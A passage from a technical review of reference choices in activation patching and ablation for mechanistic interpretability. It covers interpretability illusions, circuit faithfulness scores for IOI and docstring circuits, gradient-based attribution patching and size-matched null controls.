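In most rows, distance from natural activations was worse than chance at distinguishing misleading successes from genuine ones, so the misleading successes tended to be closer to natural activations. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small, ordinary-looking change in activations change the decision, while a genuine success often needs a larger one.

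The scores for out-of-range pathways are high partly because forcing neurons into their natural ranges nearly switches those pathways off, so the in-range pathways are a better test. Projection helped with most of them, but no method worked reliably on Qwen's he/she task. Small differences in the table also mean little, because some scores for successful interventions changed by as much as 0.21 when Liu and Chen reran one GPT-2 configuration on different hardware.

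The planted pathways also show that DAS can strongly favour a shortcut. When Liu and Chen trained DAS on models with out-of-range pathways, those pathways supplied most of the decision margin in 81% to 100% of its successes on the he/she task. On the is/are task, the share ranged from under 1% in some GPT-2 configurations to 76% in Qwen. High DAS accuracy alone is therefore poor evidence that the model normally uses the subspace. In GPT-2, penalising unnatural later activations cut the share on the he/she task from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while the success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%.

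The hidden pathways this detector can find seem much rarer in unmodified models. No successful whole-activation patch scored above 1, and at most 0.8% of successful patches using mean differences or DAS did so in any model and task. But the same cut-off detected at most 2.6% of successes through in-range planted pathways, compared with 80% to 94% for out-of-range ones, so unmodified models could still have hidden pathways that depend on unusual combinations of in-range values.

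Liu and Chen found suspicious cases in one search, which barred DAS from the direction it had originally found and from the direction in which Qwen's activations varied most. On the is/are task, 49 of the 154 remaining successes scored above 1. These are only candidates, because there is no planted pathway to switch off, and later components may respond to the forced ranges in ways that inflate the score. In a similar search in Pythia-6.9B, none of the 2,232 successes across three tasks scored above 1.

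These experiments patched the residual stream, while Makelov and colleagues expect the illusion mainly inside MLP blocks. The results support the concern that a search will use a hidden pathway if one is available, but they don't show how often MLP blocks contain one.

### Checking the patched activation

Distance checks have other weaknesses besides their poor record on misleading successes. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) is a software library for studying reward models, which score text according to human preferences. It flags any patched activation whose Mahalanobis distance, the distance from the average relative to the natural spread in each direction, exceeds 2.

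The two models in the paper have 4,096 numbers in each residual stream vector. If natural activations follow a bell-shaped distribution, a typical one has a Mahalanobis distance of about √4,096, or 64. Taken literally, a threshold of 2 would flag nearly every natural activation.

The library then labels a flagged patch pernicious if it changes the model's preference by at least 10% of the original difference, and harmless otherwise. But effect size can't determine which label is correct, because a patch that transfers the right information may have a large effect, and a dormant change may have none on the tested prompts. Nadaf reports no test of whether the labels are correct.

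Cosine similarity and vector length are simpler to check. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) used both in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, a study of how Gemma 3 27B rates its confidence in an answer it has already given. They found that the line break after the answer carries much of the information behind the rating. The table compares each altered layer 25 activation at that line break with the clean one. Steering means adding a direction that separates high-confidence trials from low-confidence ones.

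| Comparison | Cosine similarity | Ratio of lengths |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of natural trials, 5th to 95th percentile | 0.998 to 1.000 | 0.90 to 1.10 |
| Corrupted activation before patching | 0.999 | 0.94 |
| Mean ablation | 0.999 | 0.995 |
| Weaker steering | 0.999 | 0.96 and 1.04 |
| Stronger steering | 0.992 and 0.994 | 0.91 and 1.10 |

Kumaran and colleagues conclude that all these changes stay within the natural range. Their figures support this for patching, mean ablation and the weaker steering, but the cosines for the stronger steering fall below the natural 5th percentile. This gap roughly doubles the difference between vectors, since two vectors of equal length differ by about 6% of that length at a cosine of 0.998 and by about 13% at 0.992.

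The natural cosines are so high because the activations share a large constant part. Cosine similarity mostly reflects this part, so it is not very sensitive to the smaller differences that encode confidence. Subtracting the average activation before computing the cosine would make the check more sensitive.

Checking whether an altered activation is as similar to natural activations as they are to each other also favours means. In the earlier example, (3, 4) and (3, −4) have a cosine of −0.28 with each other, but each has a cosine of 0.6 with their mean, (3, 0). The mean passes easily even though it is not one of the natural vectors. Its length, 3 instead of 5, would distinguish it from them here, but in Gemma the mean had almost the same length as the clean activations.

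Kumaran and colleagues have better evidence from a control. The token after the line break moved about as far from its clean state as the line break did, but restoring it recovered −1.4% of the lost confidence, compared with 24.3% for the line break. A shift of this size therefore doesn't change the rating at every position. The control can't rule out a hidden pathway that only a change at the line break would activate.

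Projection replaces the patched activation with a nearby one that should be more natural. Grant and colleagues also propose a test that takes the part that projection removes, adds it to other natural activations, and treats the divergence as harmless if the output hardly changes. In Liu and Chen's benchmark, this test's AUROC for wrong-mechanism successes ranged from 0.23 to 0.87. The test needs enough natural examples to describe the region around the patch, and a flat approximation of a curved region can still contain points that no input produces.

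All of these checks can miss a conflict between an activation and its context. A whole activation from a random donor is at distance zero from the natural set, has a normal length and would be unchanged by a projection, even if it encodes the name of a person who isn't in the sentence. The checks can also miss the conflict when a clean activation is restored in Gemma, because the restored vector is natural but the answer tokens before it still carry averaged embeddings. Checking later layers can reveal some conflicts, as the name movers' attention patterns did under Gaussian noise.

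Another approach, which Du and colleagues also used, keeps the receiver fixed and compares two kinds of donor that both conflict with it. Kumaran and colleagues inserted line-break activations from other questions into the same set of receivers. The donors had either high or low confidence, and the lengths of the questions and answers were matched. Only donors whose confidence differed from the receiver's consistently shifted the rating towards their own level. This makes general disruption an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't show that the inserted activation worked through the model's usual pathway.

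## How the reference changes the circuits that are found and how they score

Patching one component leaves most of the model in its ordinary state. To test a circuit, researchers keep a small part of the model and replace everything else, so thousands of reference values can affect the output together. The choice of reference can therefore change a circuit's score. It can also change which circuit researchers find, because most search methods keep or discard components based on how replacing them changes the output.

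### Rescoring the IOI circuit

Wang and colleagues scored the IOI circuit at 87%, meaning that its average logit difference was 87% of the full model's. Miller and colleagues tested the same circuit in different ways.

| Choice | Original test | Alternative | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | Mean over three-name sentences | Activations from individual three-name sentences | Lower |
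| Size of the averaging set | About seven sentences per template | More sentences | Higher |
| Unit replaced | Whole heads | Connections between components | Higher, sometimes well over 100% |
| Token positions | Each head counts only at its listed positions | No distinction between positions | Lower |
| Order of calculation | Average over prompts, then divide | Divide for each prompt, then average | Higher |

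Only the first two rows concern the reference. When Miller and colleagues replaced whole heads, scores were significantly lower with activations from individual sentences than with mean activations (p = 0.00001), but the drop was not significant when they replaced connections. Two published scores for the same circuit can therefore differ for reasons unrelated to the reference.

The first two rows may have a common cause. An average over n independent sentences misses the true mean by a random error whose standard deviation is 1/√n times the standard deviation across single sentences. The error is therefore 38% as large with seven sentences as with one, and 10% as large with 100. Since an average over one sentence is a random donor, enlarging the set moves the test gradually from resampling towards true mean ablation. The scores rise as the set grows, which would happen if leftover details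 from particular sentences were disrupting the circuit. Miller and colleagues report the trend but don't test this explanation.

The third row depends on which connections stay open. When a researcher replaces whole heads, the heads in the circuit can still send their outputs to one another, whereas replacing connections lets information flow only along the ones the circuit lists. Replacing connections is closer to a test of Wang and colleagues' claim, because they specified connections as well as heads. With the listed token positions, it gave a median score well over 100%.

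A circuit that scores above 100% also fails to match the model. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4, with 5 coming from the circuit and −1 from everything else. If the reference activations change the −1 to 0, the circuit scores 125%, which is as far from the full model as 75%. *Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) explains similar scores in other circuits by noting that replacing activations can remove pathways that work against the right answer.

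Scores also vary widely between prompts, which a single percentage doesn't show. For the IOI circuit, the middle half of prompts had scores spanning up to 50 percentage points, and a few prompts scored tens of thousands of percent. Scores that extreme can arise when the full model's logit difference is close to zero. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Averaging the logit differences before dividing gives 2/2.05, or 98%. Dividing for each prompt first gives 75% and 1,000%, which average to 538%, even though the activations and the reference are the same.

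### The score of a circuit that does nothing

The reference also sets the baseline accuracy, measured when all of the model's activations are replaced. Miller and colleagues tested a circuit in Pythia-2.8B that helps the model recall which of three sports an athlete plays. Replacing all activations with their means gave an accuracy of about 33%, the same as guessing. Replacing them with activations from a matched prompt about an athlete in a different sport gave 0%, because that athlete's sport was always the wrong answer.

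The circuit itself also scored 0% with matched donors and far more with means. This doesn't refute the original study, which aimed to locate where the model recalls the sport rather than to find a complete circuit. But it does show that raw accuracies under two references are hard to compare. One remedy is to rescale the score:

recovery = (circuit − fully ablated model) / (full model − fully ablated model)

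With this formula, a circuit that adds nothing scores 0 under either reference. But false information from a donor may still overwhelm a circuit that would work with neutral replacements, and the formula can't remove that effect.

Miller and colleagues found a similar gap for a circuit that performs the docstring task, in which the model reads a Python function's argument names and must produce the next one in the function's description. When they replaced connections, the circuit scored much better with mean activations than with activations from prompts with other variable names. The circuit's discoverers had used activations from such prompts, but to replace whole heads. If they had replaced connections instead, they might have trusted their circuit less using those activations and more using means.

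Token positions also mattered for the docstring circuit, but the pattern differed from IOI. The circuit scored poorly when Miller and colleagues restricted it to its listed positions, which suggests that its heads contribute significantly at other positions in the prompt.

### A compiled model with a known circuit

In a trained model, nobody knows the true circuit, so a low score could be due to a poor circuit or an unsuitable test. Miller and colleagues therefore used two tiny transformers compiled from short programs. One reads a string of letters and outputs, at each position, the proportion of letters so far that are "x". For "y x z x w", the correct outputs are 0, 0.5, 0.333, 0.5 and 0.4.

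Only an MLP block in the first layer and an attention head in the second contribute to the output. The head also receives a direct connection from the input, which it uses only to get each letter's position. As described earlier, zero ablation removes this information, while resampling replaces it with an identical copy. A search therefore keeps the connection if it uses zero ablation and leaves it out if it uses resampling.

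A mean over strings of the same length would give the same result as resampling, because the positions are the same in every string. Miller and colleagues argue that neither circuit is wrong. The choice between them depends on whether working out the positions counts as part of the task.

This example also explains an apparent weakness in automated circuit discovery. In 2023, Conmy and colleagues introduced ACDC, an algorithm that works backwards from a model's output, replaces the activation on one connection at a time, and discards the connections where this has little effect. They compared it with two other methods on the compiled models. Subnetwork probing uses gradient descent to choose which components to keep, and head importance scoring uses gradients to estimate each component's effect.

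According to Miller and colleagues, all three methods failed to recover the full answer key because they searched with activations from other inputs, while the key listed the connections needed under zero ablation. When the researchers instead scored the searches against the connections needed under resampling, all three methods recovered the circuit perfectly in both models. Miller and colleagues had modified two of the methods to score individual connections, but used the same versions with both answer keys, so that change can't explain the improvement.

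This is the clearest evidence that changing the reference can change the correct circuit, because the program determines what each connection carries. But the models are too small and artificial to show how often this happens in trained language models.

### Searches that vary under one reference

Two searches of a trained model can return different circuits even when the reference stays the same. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) used ACDC on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to copy the next token of a sequence that had appeared earlier in the prompt. The researchers grouped tokens into four bands by their frequency in the training data and added a mixed-frequency control set. They ran three searches for each model and token set, which gave 75 circuits.

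The circuits from different bands contained different connections, and the circuits for rare tokens were larger. These differences do not necessarily mean that the models process rare and common tokens differently, because connections found for only one band also helped with the others. In every model above 70 million parameters, the connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated searches within a band also found different sets of connections that did the same job.

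If a search selects different connections under two references, it hasn't necessarily found different mechanisms. A researcher would first need to show that the two circuits differ more than circuits from repeated searches with the same reference do. They could then test each circuit under the other reference to see whether the difference affects what the circuit can do.

Bayat Makou and colleagues also measured how much the unit of replacement matters. A loose test kept every outgoing connection from any component that sends information within the circuit, while a strict test kept only the connections ACDC had selected. Accuracy was up to 85 percentage points higher in the loose test than in the strict one. But for the IOI circuit, keeping only the listed connections had raised the score. The extra connections may mostly help with copying but, on balance, work against the right answer in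 IOI. If a study changes both the unit and the reference, we can't tell which change caused the result.

### Estimating patches from gradients

Exact patching requires a separate run for every component or connection. In Senthil Kumar's graphs, GPT-2 small has 2,041 connections and Qwen3-4B has 43,993, so a full search is slow. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together. It uses the gradient, which measures how quickly the output metric changes when an activation changes slightly. For a component with activation a and reference r,

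estimated effect = (r − a) · gradient

When a and r are vectors, the formula multiplies matching entries and adds the results. For a connection, the method uses the gradient at the input of the receiving component.

The score depends directly on the reference, so changing the reference can reorder components even if every gradient stays the same. In the earlier worked example, the output is the sum of A and B, so both gradients are 1 and the estimates equal the exact effects. Changing the reference from zeros to dataset means still moves the top rank from A to B.

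The reference also affects the accuracy of the estimate. Suppose a later layer computes max(0, A − 4). When A is 7, the layer outputs 3 and its gradient is 1. With the mean of 4 as the reference, the estimated effect is −3, which is correct. With a reference of zero, the estimate is −7, although the output falls by only 3.

The estimate fails in a different way when A is 1. The layer then outputs 0 and has a gradient of 0, so the estimated effect is 0 for every reference. In fact, inserting a donor's value of 7 would raise the output to 3. Li and Subramani describe two methods that try to improve on the simple estimate:

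- **Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG)** averages the gradient over several points between the clean input and the corrupted one. In this example, five points running from 7 towards 1 are 7, 5.8, 4.6, 3.4 and 2.2. The gradient is 1 at the first three and 0 at the others, so the estimate is 6 × 0.6 = 3.6, much closer to the true value of 3.
- **Relevance patching (RelP)** changes how the gradient passes through the model. For example, it treats attention patterns and the normalisation scale as fixed.

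With EAP-IG, the reference input determines both the difference r − a and the points where the method measures the gradient. The resulting scores still only approximate those from exact patching. Senthil Kumar compared a version of EAP-IG with exact patching on a simplified graph of GPT-2 small with 325 connections. On 16 IOI examples, its ranking of the connections had a correlation of 0.545 with the ranking from exact patching, compared with −0.055 for a random ranking.

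### Different references for the estimate and the test

*FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026) measured what happens when the gradient estimate and the actual intervention use different references. It used a simulation of the fruit fly's motion-vision system, with wiring based on a map of real neurons. The simulation has 604 classes of connection, few enough for Dhawan to intervene on every one and measure its true effect.

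Dhawan distinguished four replacements for the current that a connection carries: zero, its average over time on the same movie, its average over movies with other directions of motion, and its frame-by-frame values from the other behaviour under study. Dhawan used the average over the other movies as the main reference because the same-movie average retained information about the movie, much as the mean over a class's own examples preserves information about the class.

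The table compares two simple gradient estimates with the true effects of inserting that average. AUROC measures how well a score separates important connections from unimportant ones, and the rank correlation compares how the estimates and the true effects rank all the connections.

| Reference used in the estimate | AUROC | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average from other movies, as in the test | 0.970 | 0.872 |
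| Zero | 0.933 | 0.126 |

With the wrong reference, the estimate still separated important connections from unimportant ones, but it mostly failed to rank them correctly. This is probably because the zero-based estimate gives high scores to connections whose activations are large and vary little across inputs. Replacing such activations with their average changes them little, so the true effect is small.

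Some of the lost ranking accuracy may come from connections with near-zero effects, whose order Dhawan advises against interpreting. But the matching estimate ranked the same connections well, so noise in the measured effects can't explain the difference. The result comes from a recurrent model of fly vision, and the gap could be a different size in a language model.

Using the same reference to rank components and to remove the rest doesn't guarantee the best circuit either. Guo and colleagues ranked the 24 attention and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small on factual questions, kept the top two and zeroed the other 22. Ranking the blocks by zeroing each one left a model with 57.4% accuracy and 26.4% of its original logit difference, compared with 70.0% and 78.5% when they ranked the blocks by swapping in activations from similar prompts. A block's effect when the rest of the model is intact may not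 predict how useful it is when almost all the other blocks are zeroed.

### Docstring circuits that fail with means

Senthil Kumar's main experiments trained a small add-on for each model so that a behaviour would work through fewer connections. Each closed connection carried its activation from a matched prompt with a different answer, so a component's input was

input = clean contributions from open connections + matched contributions from closed connections

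The procedure alternated between removing the weakest connections and training the add-on to reproduce the original model's outputs using those that remained. With matched replacements, the resulting docstring circuits had an accuracy of 0.97 with about 3 connections in Gemma-3-1B, 1.00 with about 519 in Llama-3.2-1B, and 1.00 with about 697 in Llama-3.2-3B.

Senthil Kumar also tested docstring circuits in these models with means on the closed connections.

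| Model | Connections kept | Share of all connections | Accuracy with means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 64 of 3,537 | 1.8% | 0.00 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 512 of 20,329 | 2.5% | 0.00 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 512 of 8,993 | 5.7% | 0.92 |

These circuits differ in size from those in the matched tests, so comparing the two sets of scores doesn't isolate the effect of the reference. The two scores of 0.00 are still striking, because guessing among the four argument names would give 0.25. On every example, at least one wrong name scored at least as high as the right one. The means may therefore have pushed the model towards wrong answers, rather than only removing information.

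The add-on's training can't fully explain the sensitivity, because circuits from the original models were similarly sensitive with a comparable share of connections closed. Training might still have contributed by making the model depend on matched activations in the closed connections. Senthil Kumar suggests that sensitivity grows as more connections are replaced. The table fits this, but it contains only three circuits, each from a different model.

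In Miller and colleagues' experiments, a docstring circuit scored better with mean activations than with activations from other prompts. The two studies used different models and circuits, and they show that neither reference always gives higher scores.

### Task circuits tested with zeros and means

Changing the reference doesn't always change the conclusion. Li and Subramani studied whether a circuit matters for a task and whether it matters more for that task than for others. They scored components on 1,000 examples of each of six tasks, selected the top 10% for each example, and defined each task's circuit as the components selected on at least half of its examples.

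They then ablated the circuit itself, which is the reverse of a faithfulness test. They used two measures:

- **Necessity** is how much more accuracy the model loses without the circuit than without a random set of the same size and make-up, divided by the original accuracy.
- **The specificity gap** is how many more percentage points of accuracy a task loses without its own circuit than without another task's circuit.

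The table gives averages over the five models and six tasks. The means came from corrupted versions of the task's prompts.

| Circuit | Necessity, zeros | Necessity, means | Specificity gap, zeros | Specificity gap, means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Heads and MLP blocks, RelP | 0.11 | 0.14 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 0.49 | 0.49 | 29.4 | 36.1 |
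| Neurons, RelP | 0.50 | 0.45 | 26.8 | 30.7 |

Whether the reference is zeros or means, circuits made of heads and MLP blocks matter almost as much for other tasks as for their own, while circuits made of neurons are much more specific. Results for individual models varied more between the two references. In Llama-3.2-3B, for example, the specificity gap for neurons chosen by EAP-IG rose from 19.9 points with zeros to 32.2 with means.

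The agreement applies only to testing a circuit already found. Li and Subramani used matched counterfactuals for every search and changed the reference only when they removed the circuit. A search based on zeros or means might have selected different components. Both measures also compare two ablations that use the same reference, so some of the general damage from zeroing should cancel out.

The choice of gradient method strongly affected the circuits. For the same task, the circuits of heads and MLP blocks that EAP-IG and RelP found had an overlap score of 0.23, where 0 means no shared components and 1 means identical circuits. The EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped more, with a score of 0.56.

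### An MLP block that ranks first under three references

Guo and colleagues measured how much each block of GPT-2 small affected factual answers. The first MLP block ranked first whether they replaced activations with those from another prompt, the mean or zero. They scored each block by averaging the squared changes in the answer margin and dividing by twice the margin's variance.

| Block | Swap | Mean | Zero |
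|---|---|---|---|
| First MLP block | 0.170 | 0.103 | 0.078 |
| Tenth attention block | 0.038 | 0.027 | 0.009 |

Guo and colleagues describe the mean as a gentler replacement than zero, but the mean did more damage to both of these blocks. The same block is therefore the most important under each reference, although the size of its effect differs.

This ranking seems to conflict with the paper's other result, in which zeroing put the same MLP block ninth on a separate baseline measure of importance. Both rankings used zero as the reference, so something else must explain the difference. It may be how the scores combine changes across prompts, since increases and decreases cancel in a signed average but not when they are squared.

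The MLP block also kept its lead over the attention block when Guo and colleagues swapped in activations from random factual prompts or IOI prompts, or replaced the block's output with Gaussian noise. But the attention block's score was almost twice as high with IOI prompts (0.083) as with similar factual prompts (0.044). A component with a large lead can stay first under many references even when the scores of weaker components change enough to reorder them.

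### Why some comparisons agree and others don't

These cases differ most clearly in how much of the model the researchers replaced. Guo and colleagues replaced one block out of 24. Li and Subramani's larger circuits typically contained tens of heads and MLP blocks, out of 234 to 1,188. By contrast, the IOI test replaced about 99% of all head-position pairs, and the docstring tests that used mean activations replaced 94% to 98% of connections.

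Small differences can add up when a test replaces many connections at once. Suppose that switching references changes each connection's effect on the logit difference by 0.005, which is negligible for a single connection. Over 2,000 connections, the total change is 10 if all the changes have the same sign, or typically about 0.2 if their signs are random. The full model's average logit difference on IOI is 3.56, so a change of 10 would completely alter the score.

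Li and Subramani provide some direct evidence. When they raised the share of examples in which a neuron had to appear from 50% to 75%, the neuron circuits shrank to between a tenth and a fifth of their original size. The correlation between the accuracy drops from zero replacement and those from mean replacement rose from 0.86 to 0.98 for EAP-IG and from 0.80 to 0.97 for RelP. But the stricter rule also changed which neurons remained, so the number of neurons replaced may not be the only cause. The correlation did not rise similarly when circuits of heads and MLP blocks shrank.

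Constant content can make references disagree even when very little is replaced. The compiled model shows this for one connection, and zeroing at most four numbers ruined LLaMA2-7B in Sun and colleagues' experiment. This explains why zeros can disagree with references that keep the constant content, but not the gap between means and individual donors in the IOI test, because both keep whatever is constant across the three-name sentences. Conflicting details from the donors, combined with later layers that respond non-linearly, are a more likely cause of that gap.

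The choice of reference could also affect a search when heads are redundant. Suppose two heads copy the right name and one copy is enough. Each head also adds a constant 0.3 to the logit difference, and the search discards any head whose removal lowers that difference by less than 0.1.

- **Mean ablation:** Removing the first head costs nothing, because the second still copies the name and the mean keeps the constant. The search discards the first head, but it must then keep the second.
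- **Zero ablation:** Removing either head costs 0.3, so the search keeps both.
- **Matched counterfactual:** The first head copies the donor's wrong name, which competes with the second head's answer. If this costs at least 0.1, the search keeps both heads, although the model could manage with one.

Under mean ablation, the search order also decides which head survives. Bayat Makou and colleagues use similar reasoning to explain why small differences in token frequency lead ACDC to different connections that do the same job. Extending that explanation to references is an inference. One could test this directly by planting two interchangeable heads in a model and repeating the search with each reference and in both orders.

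## Choosing, checking and reporting a reference

Four papers give direct advice on choosing a reference. Their recommendations differ, largely because they use ablation to answer different questions.

### The published recommendations

Zhang and Nanda recommend token replacement whenever suitable tokens exist. The corrupted prompt is then an ordinary sentence, so it produces ordinary activations. They would use Gaussian noise only when the tokens don't line up or have no close equivalents.

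Heimersheim and Nanda also prefer corrupted prompts to zeros and means in most situations, because a researcher can change one feature of the prompt and hold the others fixed. For exploration, they recommend prompts that differ narrowly, to help show what each component tracks. To confirm a circuit, they recommend a wide set of prompts that vary everything the circuit is supposed to handle. The researcher then replaces all activations outside the circuit and checks whether the behaviour survives.

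A narrow set of prompts would make this second test too easy to pass. Suppose the prompts differ only in the names they contain, and the proposed circuit lacks a head that tracks word order. The donor prompt has the same word order, so the incomplete circuit still passes.

Miller and colleagues argue that the reference partly defines the task, so a researcher should first decide what the circuit has to do. They therefore don't recommend one reference for every study. For an IOI circuit, they recommend zeros if the circuit should include the mechanism that makes the model output a name, and mean activations if the circuit only has to produce the right name once that mechanism is in place.

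A mean over general text would also include the first mechanism. The next word in general text is rarely a name, so using this mean would remove most of the signal to output a name. Unlike zeros, it would keep the constants that the model needs for all text.

Li and Janson want to know how well the model could perform without the component, which an optimal constant measures by definition. They object that matched counterfactuals need nearly parallel prompts, which must be designed for each task and may not exist for more general behaviours. But they accept that a well-built counterfactual may have been the best earlier measure of the information a component supplies, since the tokens shared by the two prompts limit conflicts.

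### Where the advice conflicts

Heimersheim and Nanda value counterfactuals because they leave some information in place, but Li and Janson consider this a flaw. Their objection matters less when a researcher only wants to know whether a component carries one property.

Heimersheim and Nanda call the mean only slightly more principled than zero, while Miller and colleagues consider the mean and resampling the two more principled choices, because both keep the constant part of the activation.

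One objection to the mean is that it is only a cheap substitute for resampling. Let f(x, r) be the output on input x when the reference is r. A researcher can then measure three things:

- f(x, r) for a single random donor
- the average of f(x, r) over many donors
- f(x, average r), which is mean ablation

The second measurement is the right one for finding the model's typical behaviour when a component's value is unrelated to the input. It needs a separate run for each donor, while mean ablation approximates it with one run per input.

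But many studies use only one donor per input, which takes no more compute than the mean and pushes the model towards that donor's answer. Averaging the score over many donors makes it more stable, but each run still feeds the circuit misleading evidence. The mean replaces that evidence with a blend of many names, so it can be the better choice for testing whether a circuit works without a strong competing signal, even when there is enough compute for resampling.

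### From the question to the reference

The table turns this advice into a starting point.

| Question | Reference | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| What happens if an engineer deletes the component? | Zero | The drop may come from a missing constant, not from lost information about the input |
| Does the model need the information that varies across inputs? | Mean over a stated dataset, or many random donors | The mean may be a value no input produces, and donors insert false information |
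| Can the component's class signal change the output? | Opposite-class mean, with the own-class mean as a control | The mean carries everything else that members of the class share |
| Does the component carry one specific property? | Matched counterfactual | The test misses anything the two prompts share, and a false signal can override a sound one |
| How well could the model perform without the component? | Optimal constant | The constant may supply a common answer or activate a backup |

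A study may need more than one of these references. For example, someone who wants to shrink a model and also explain what the removed heads did can use zero ablation for the first goal but needs another reference for the second.

### Controlling for the size of the change

References move activations by different distances, so a larger effect may only reflect a larger change. Suppose a component's average activation has length 10, and individual activations typically lie 3 away from that average. Using root mean squares, the typical distances are:

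- **Mean:** 3
- **Random donor:** √(3² + 3²) = 4.2
- **Zero:** √(10² + 3²) = 10.4

A random donor moves the activation √2 times as far as the mean does, because the donor's activation varies as well as the current input's. For a matched counterfactual, the distance depends on how much the changed property affects the component. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that interaction effects between components also depend on distance.

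Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, tested how much of an ablation's damage comes from its size and location alone. MambaVision is an image classifier that combines attention blocks with Mamba blocks, which pass information along a sequence through a running state. For each block, Kousar and Zia compared mean ablation with a size-matched null:

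1. They calculated the change that mean ablation makes to the block's output.
2. They shuffled the entries of that change. For example, (3, 0, −4) might become (−4, 3, 0), which also has length 5.
3. They added the shuffled change to the original output and measured the loss of accuracy.

If the real ablation does more damage than the shuffled change, the damage depends on what the ablation removed. If the two do equal damage, the model may be sensitive to any change of that size at that point.

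In the smallest MambaVision model, one attention block appeared to be the most important of the 12 blocks because mean-ablating it lowered accuracy over 50,000 images by 1.13 percentage points. But shuffled changes to the same block lowered accuracy by 1.29 points on average, and a second null, which flipped the signs of randomly chosen entries without moving them, lowered it by 1.35 points. So the block's top ranking is not evidence that its computation matters most.

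Replacing outputs with those from random images would not have revealed this problem. This replacement ranked the 12 blocks in almost the same order as mean ablation, with a correlation of 0.96, and put the same block first. Two references can agree because both disturb the same sensitive points.

The content of the attention blocks matters when all six are removed together, though the study's tests of single blocks didn't show this. Removing all six lowered performance by 20.58 points, about seven times the sum of their separate effects. Shuffled changes to all six lowered it by only 7.81 points. All blocks in a stage used the same shuffle, so their changes stayed aligned.

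Comparisons with the nulls also showed an effect of content in single blocks of two attention-only image models. Real ablation did up to 4.2 points more damage than the null in DeiT-Small and up to 1.0 point more in Swin-T. The differences in MambaVision were much smaller, partly because removing any one block did so little damage. As a fraction of that damage, the effect of content on accuracy in the smallest MambaVision was about as large as in Swin-T.

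A null can be unnatural too. In DeiT-Small's first layer, shuffling caused a drop of 10.1 points and the real ablation a drop of only 1.4, possibly because shuffling moved large values into entries that are normally small. Flipping signs avoids this, but it leaves about half of the real change intact. Results from a single shuffle can also be misleading. One Swin-T block seemed to have a content effect of 1.65 points with one shuffle, but only 0.32 with ten.

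The averaging set also affected the comparison. When Kousar and Zia used larger images and recalculated the means for them, real ablation did an average of 0.23 points more damage than the null. When they reused the means from smaller images, the difference disappeared.

Researchers who ablate a group of sparse autoencoder units can control for the size of the ablation by also ablating a comparison group whose combined contribution to the residual stream has about the same norm. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) builds this comparison group by adding other active units in random order until the norms roughly match. Matching only the number of units would not equalize the norms, because some units contribute much more than others.

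### What counts as equal strength

Length is only one measure of strength, and Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared several in *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*. A code lists how active each autoencoder unit is, and different codes can describe the same activation about equally well. They built patches from the difference between the donor's and receiver's codes, using the same group of units each time, and compared patches from the autoencoder's own codes with patches from refitted codes.

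They scaled each refitted patch to match the original patch in total length, in length at each token, or in how far it moved the model's output probabilities (measured by KL divergence). The main task was to choose between "is" and "are".

On 304 new inputs in Llama-3.1-8B, the original patches made the donor's answer score higher than the receiver's in 175 cases. Refitted patches of the same total length failed in 11 of these cases and succeeded in one where the original patch had failed. When Zhang and colleagues matched the output change instead of total length, the refitted patches reproduced every success and failure. The original and refitted patches differed in effect by an average of 0.181 logits with matched length and 0.021 with matched output change.

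On 24 inputs where Gemma chose between "himself" and "herself", matching the length at each token worked best, with an average difference of 0.012 logits, compared with 0.047 for matching the output change and 0.085 for matching total length. The original and refitted patches pointed in nearly the same direction but spread their length differently across tokens. The sample is small, and the model and units also differ from those in the Llama test, so the task may not explain the reversal.

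Matching the output change has a built-in advantage because it uses the output on the same input that the researcher then evaluates. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat it as a diagnostic for remaining differences, not as proof that two patches use the same mechanism. It would also be a poor control for comparing how much two references affect the output, since it would remove much of that difference.

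Some patches can't be matched within a reasonable range of scaling. In a harder test on the "himself" and "herself" task, only 16 of 40 inputs could reach the target output change. Zhang and colleagues recommend reporting the failed matches too, because results from successful matches alone can leave out the hardest cases.

### A head that matters under zero and a counterfactual but not the mean

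Suppose ablating a head lowers the logit difference by 4 with zeros, by 0 with the dataset mean, and by 4 with a matched counterfactual. A small model can produce exactly this pattern. It has two heads, H and G, that both carry the class c, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability:

H = 4 + c

G = c

The next layer calculates H − 4 + G and limits the result to between −1 and 1. The logit difference is 4 × c × the limited value.

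| Replacement for H | Logit difference, c = +1 | Logit difference, c = −1 | Average drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Zero | −4 | 4 | 4 |
| Dataset mean (4) | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Matched counterfactual | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Setting H's activation to zero does damage because it removes a constant part that the next layer depends on. Without that constant, the model gives the answer for c = −1 on every input, so the average drop of 4 comes from a drop of 8 on the other class and no drop on c = −1. Replacing H's activation with its mean keeps the constant, and G still supplies the class. Replacing it with the counterfactual activation gives H the opposite class signal from G, and the two signals cancel.

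In a real model, the researcher would see only the three average drops, and several other explanations could fit them. Comparing the mean with the counterfactual helps narrow these down. If the output were linear and the classes balanced, removing the class signal with the mean would cause half the drop that reversing it with the counterfactual does. A drop of 0 with the mean, instead of the expected 2, suggests that the mean kept some class information or that the later layers respond non-linearly.

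| Possible explanation | Next test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Later layers need the head's constant part | Subtract only the head's average and keep its variation | About the same drop as with zero |
| Zeroing enlarges other components' contributions through normalisation | Zero the head with the normalisation factor held fixed | The drop shrinks or disappears |
| The model is sensitive to any change of this size at this point | Apply size-matched nulls for both zero and the counterfactual | The nulls do similar damage |
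| The mean kept class information | Use the midpoint of each matched pair | The midpoint causes a drop |
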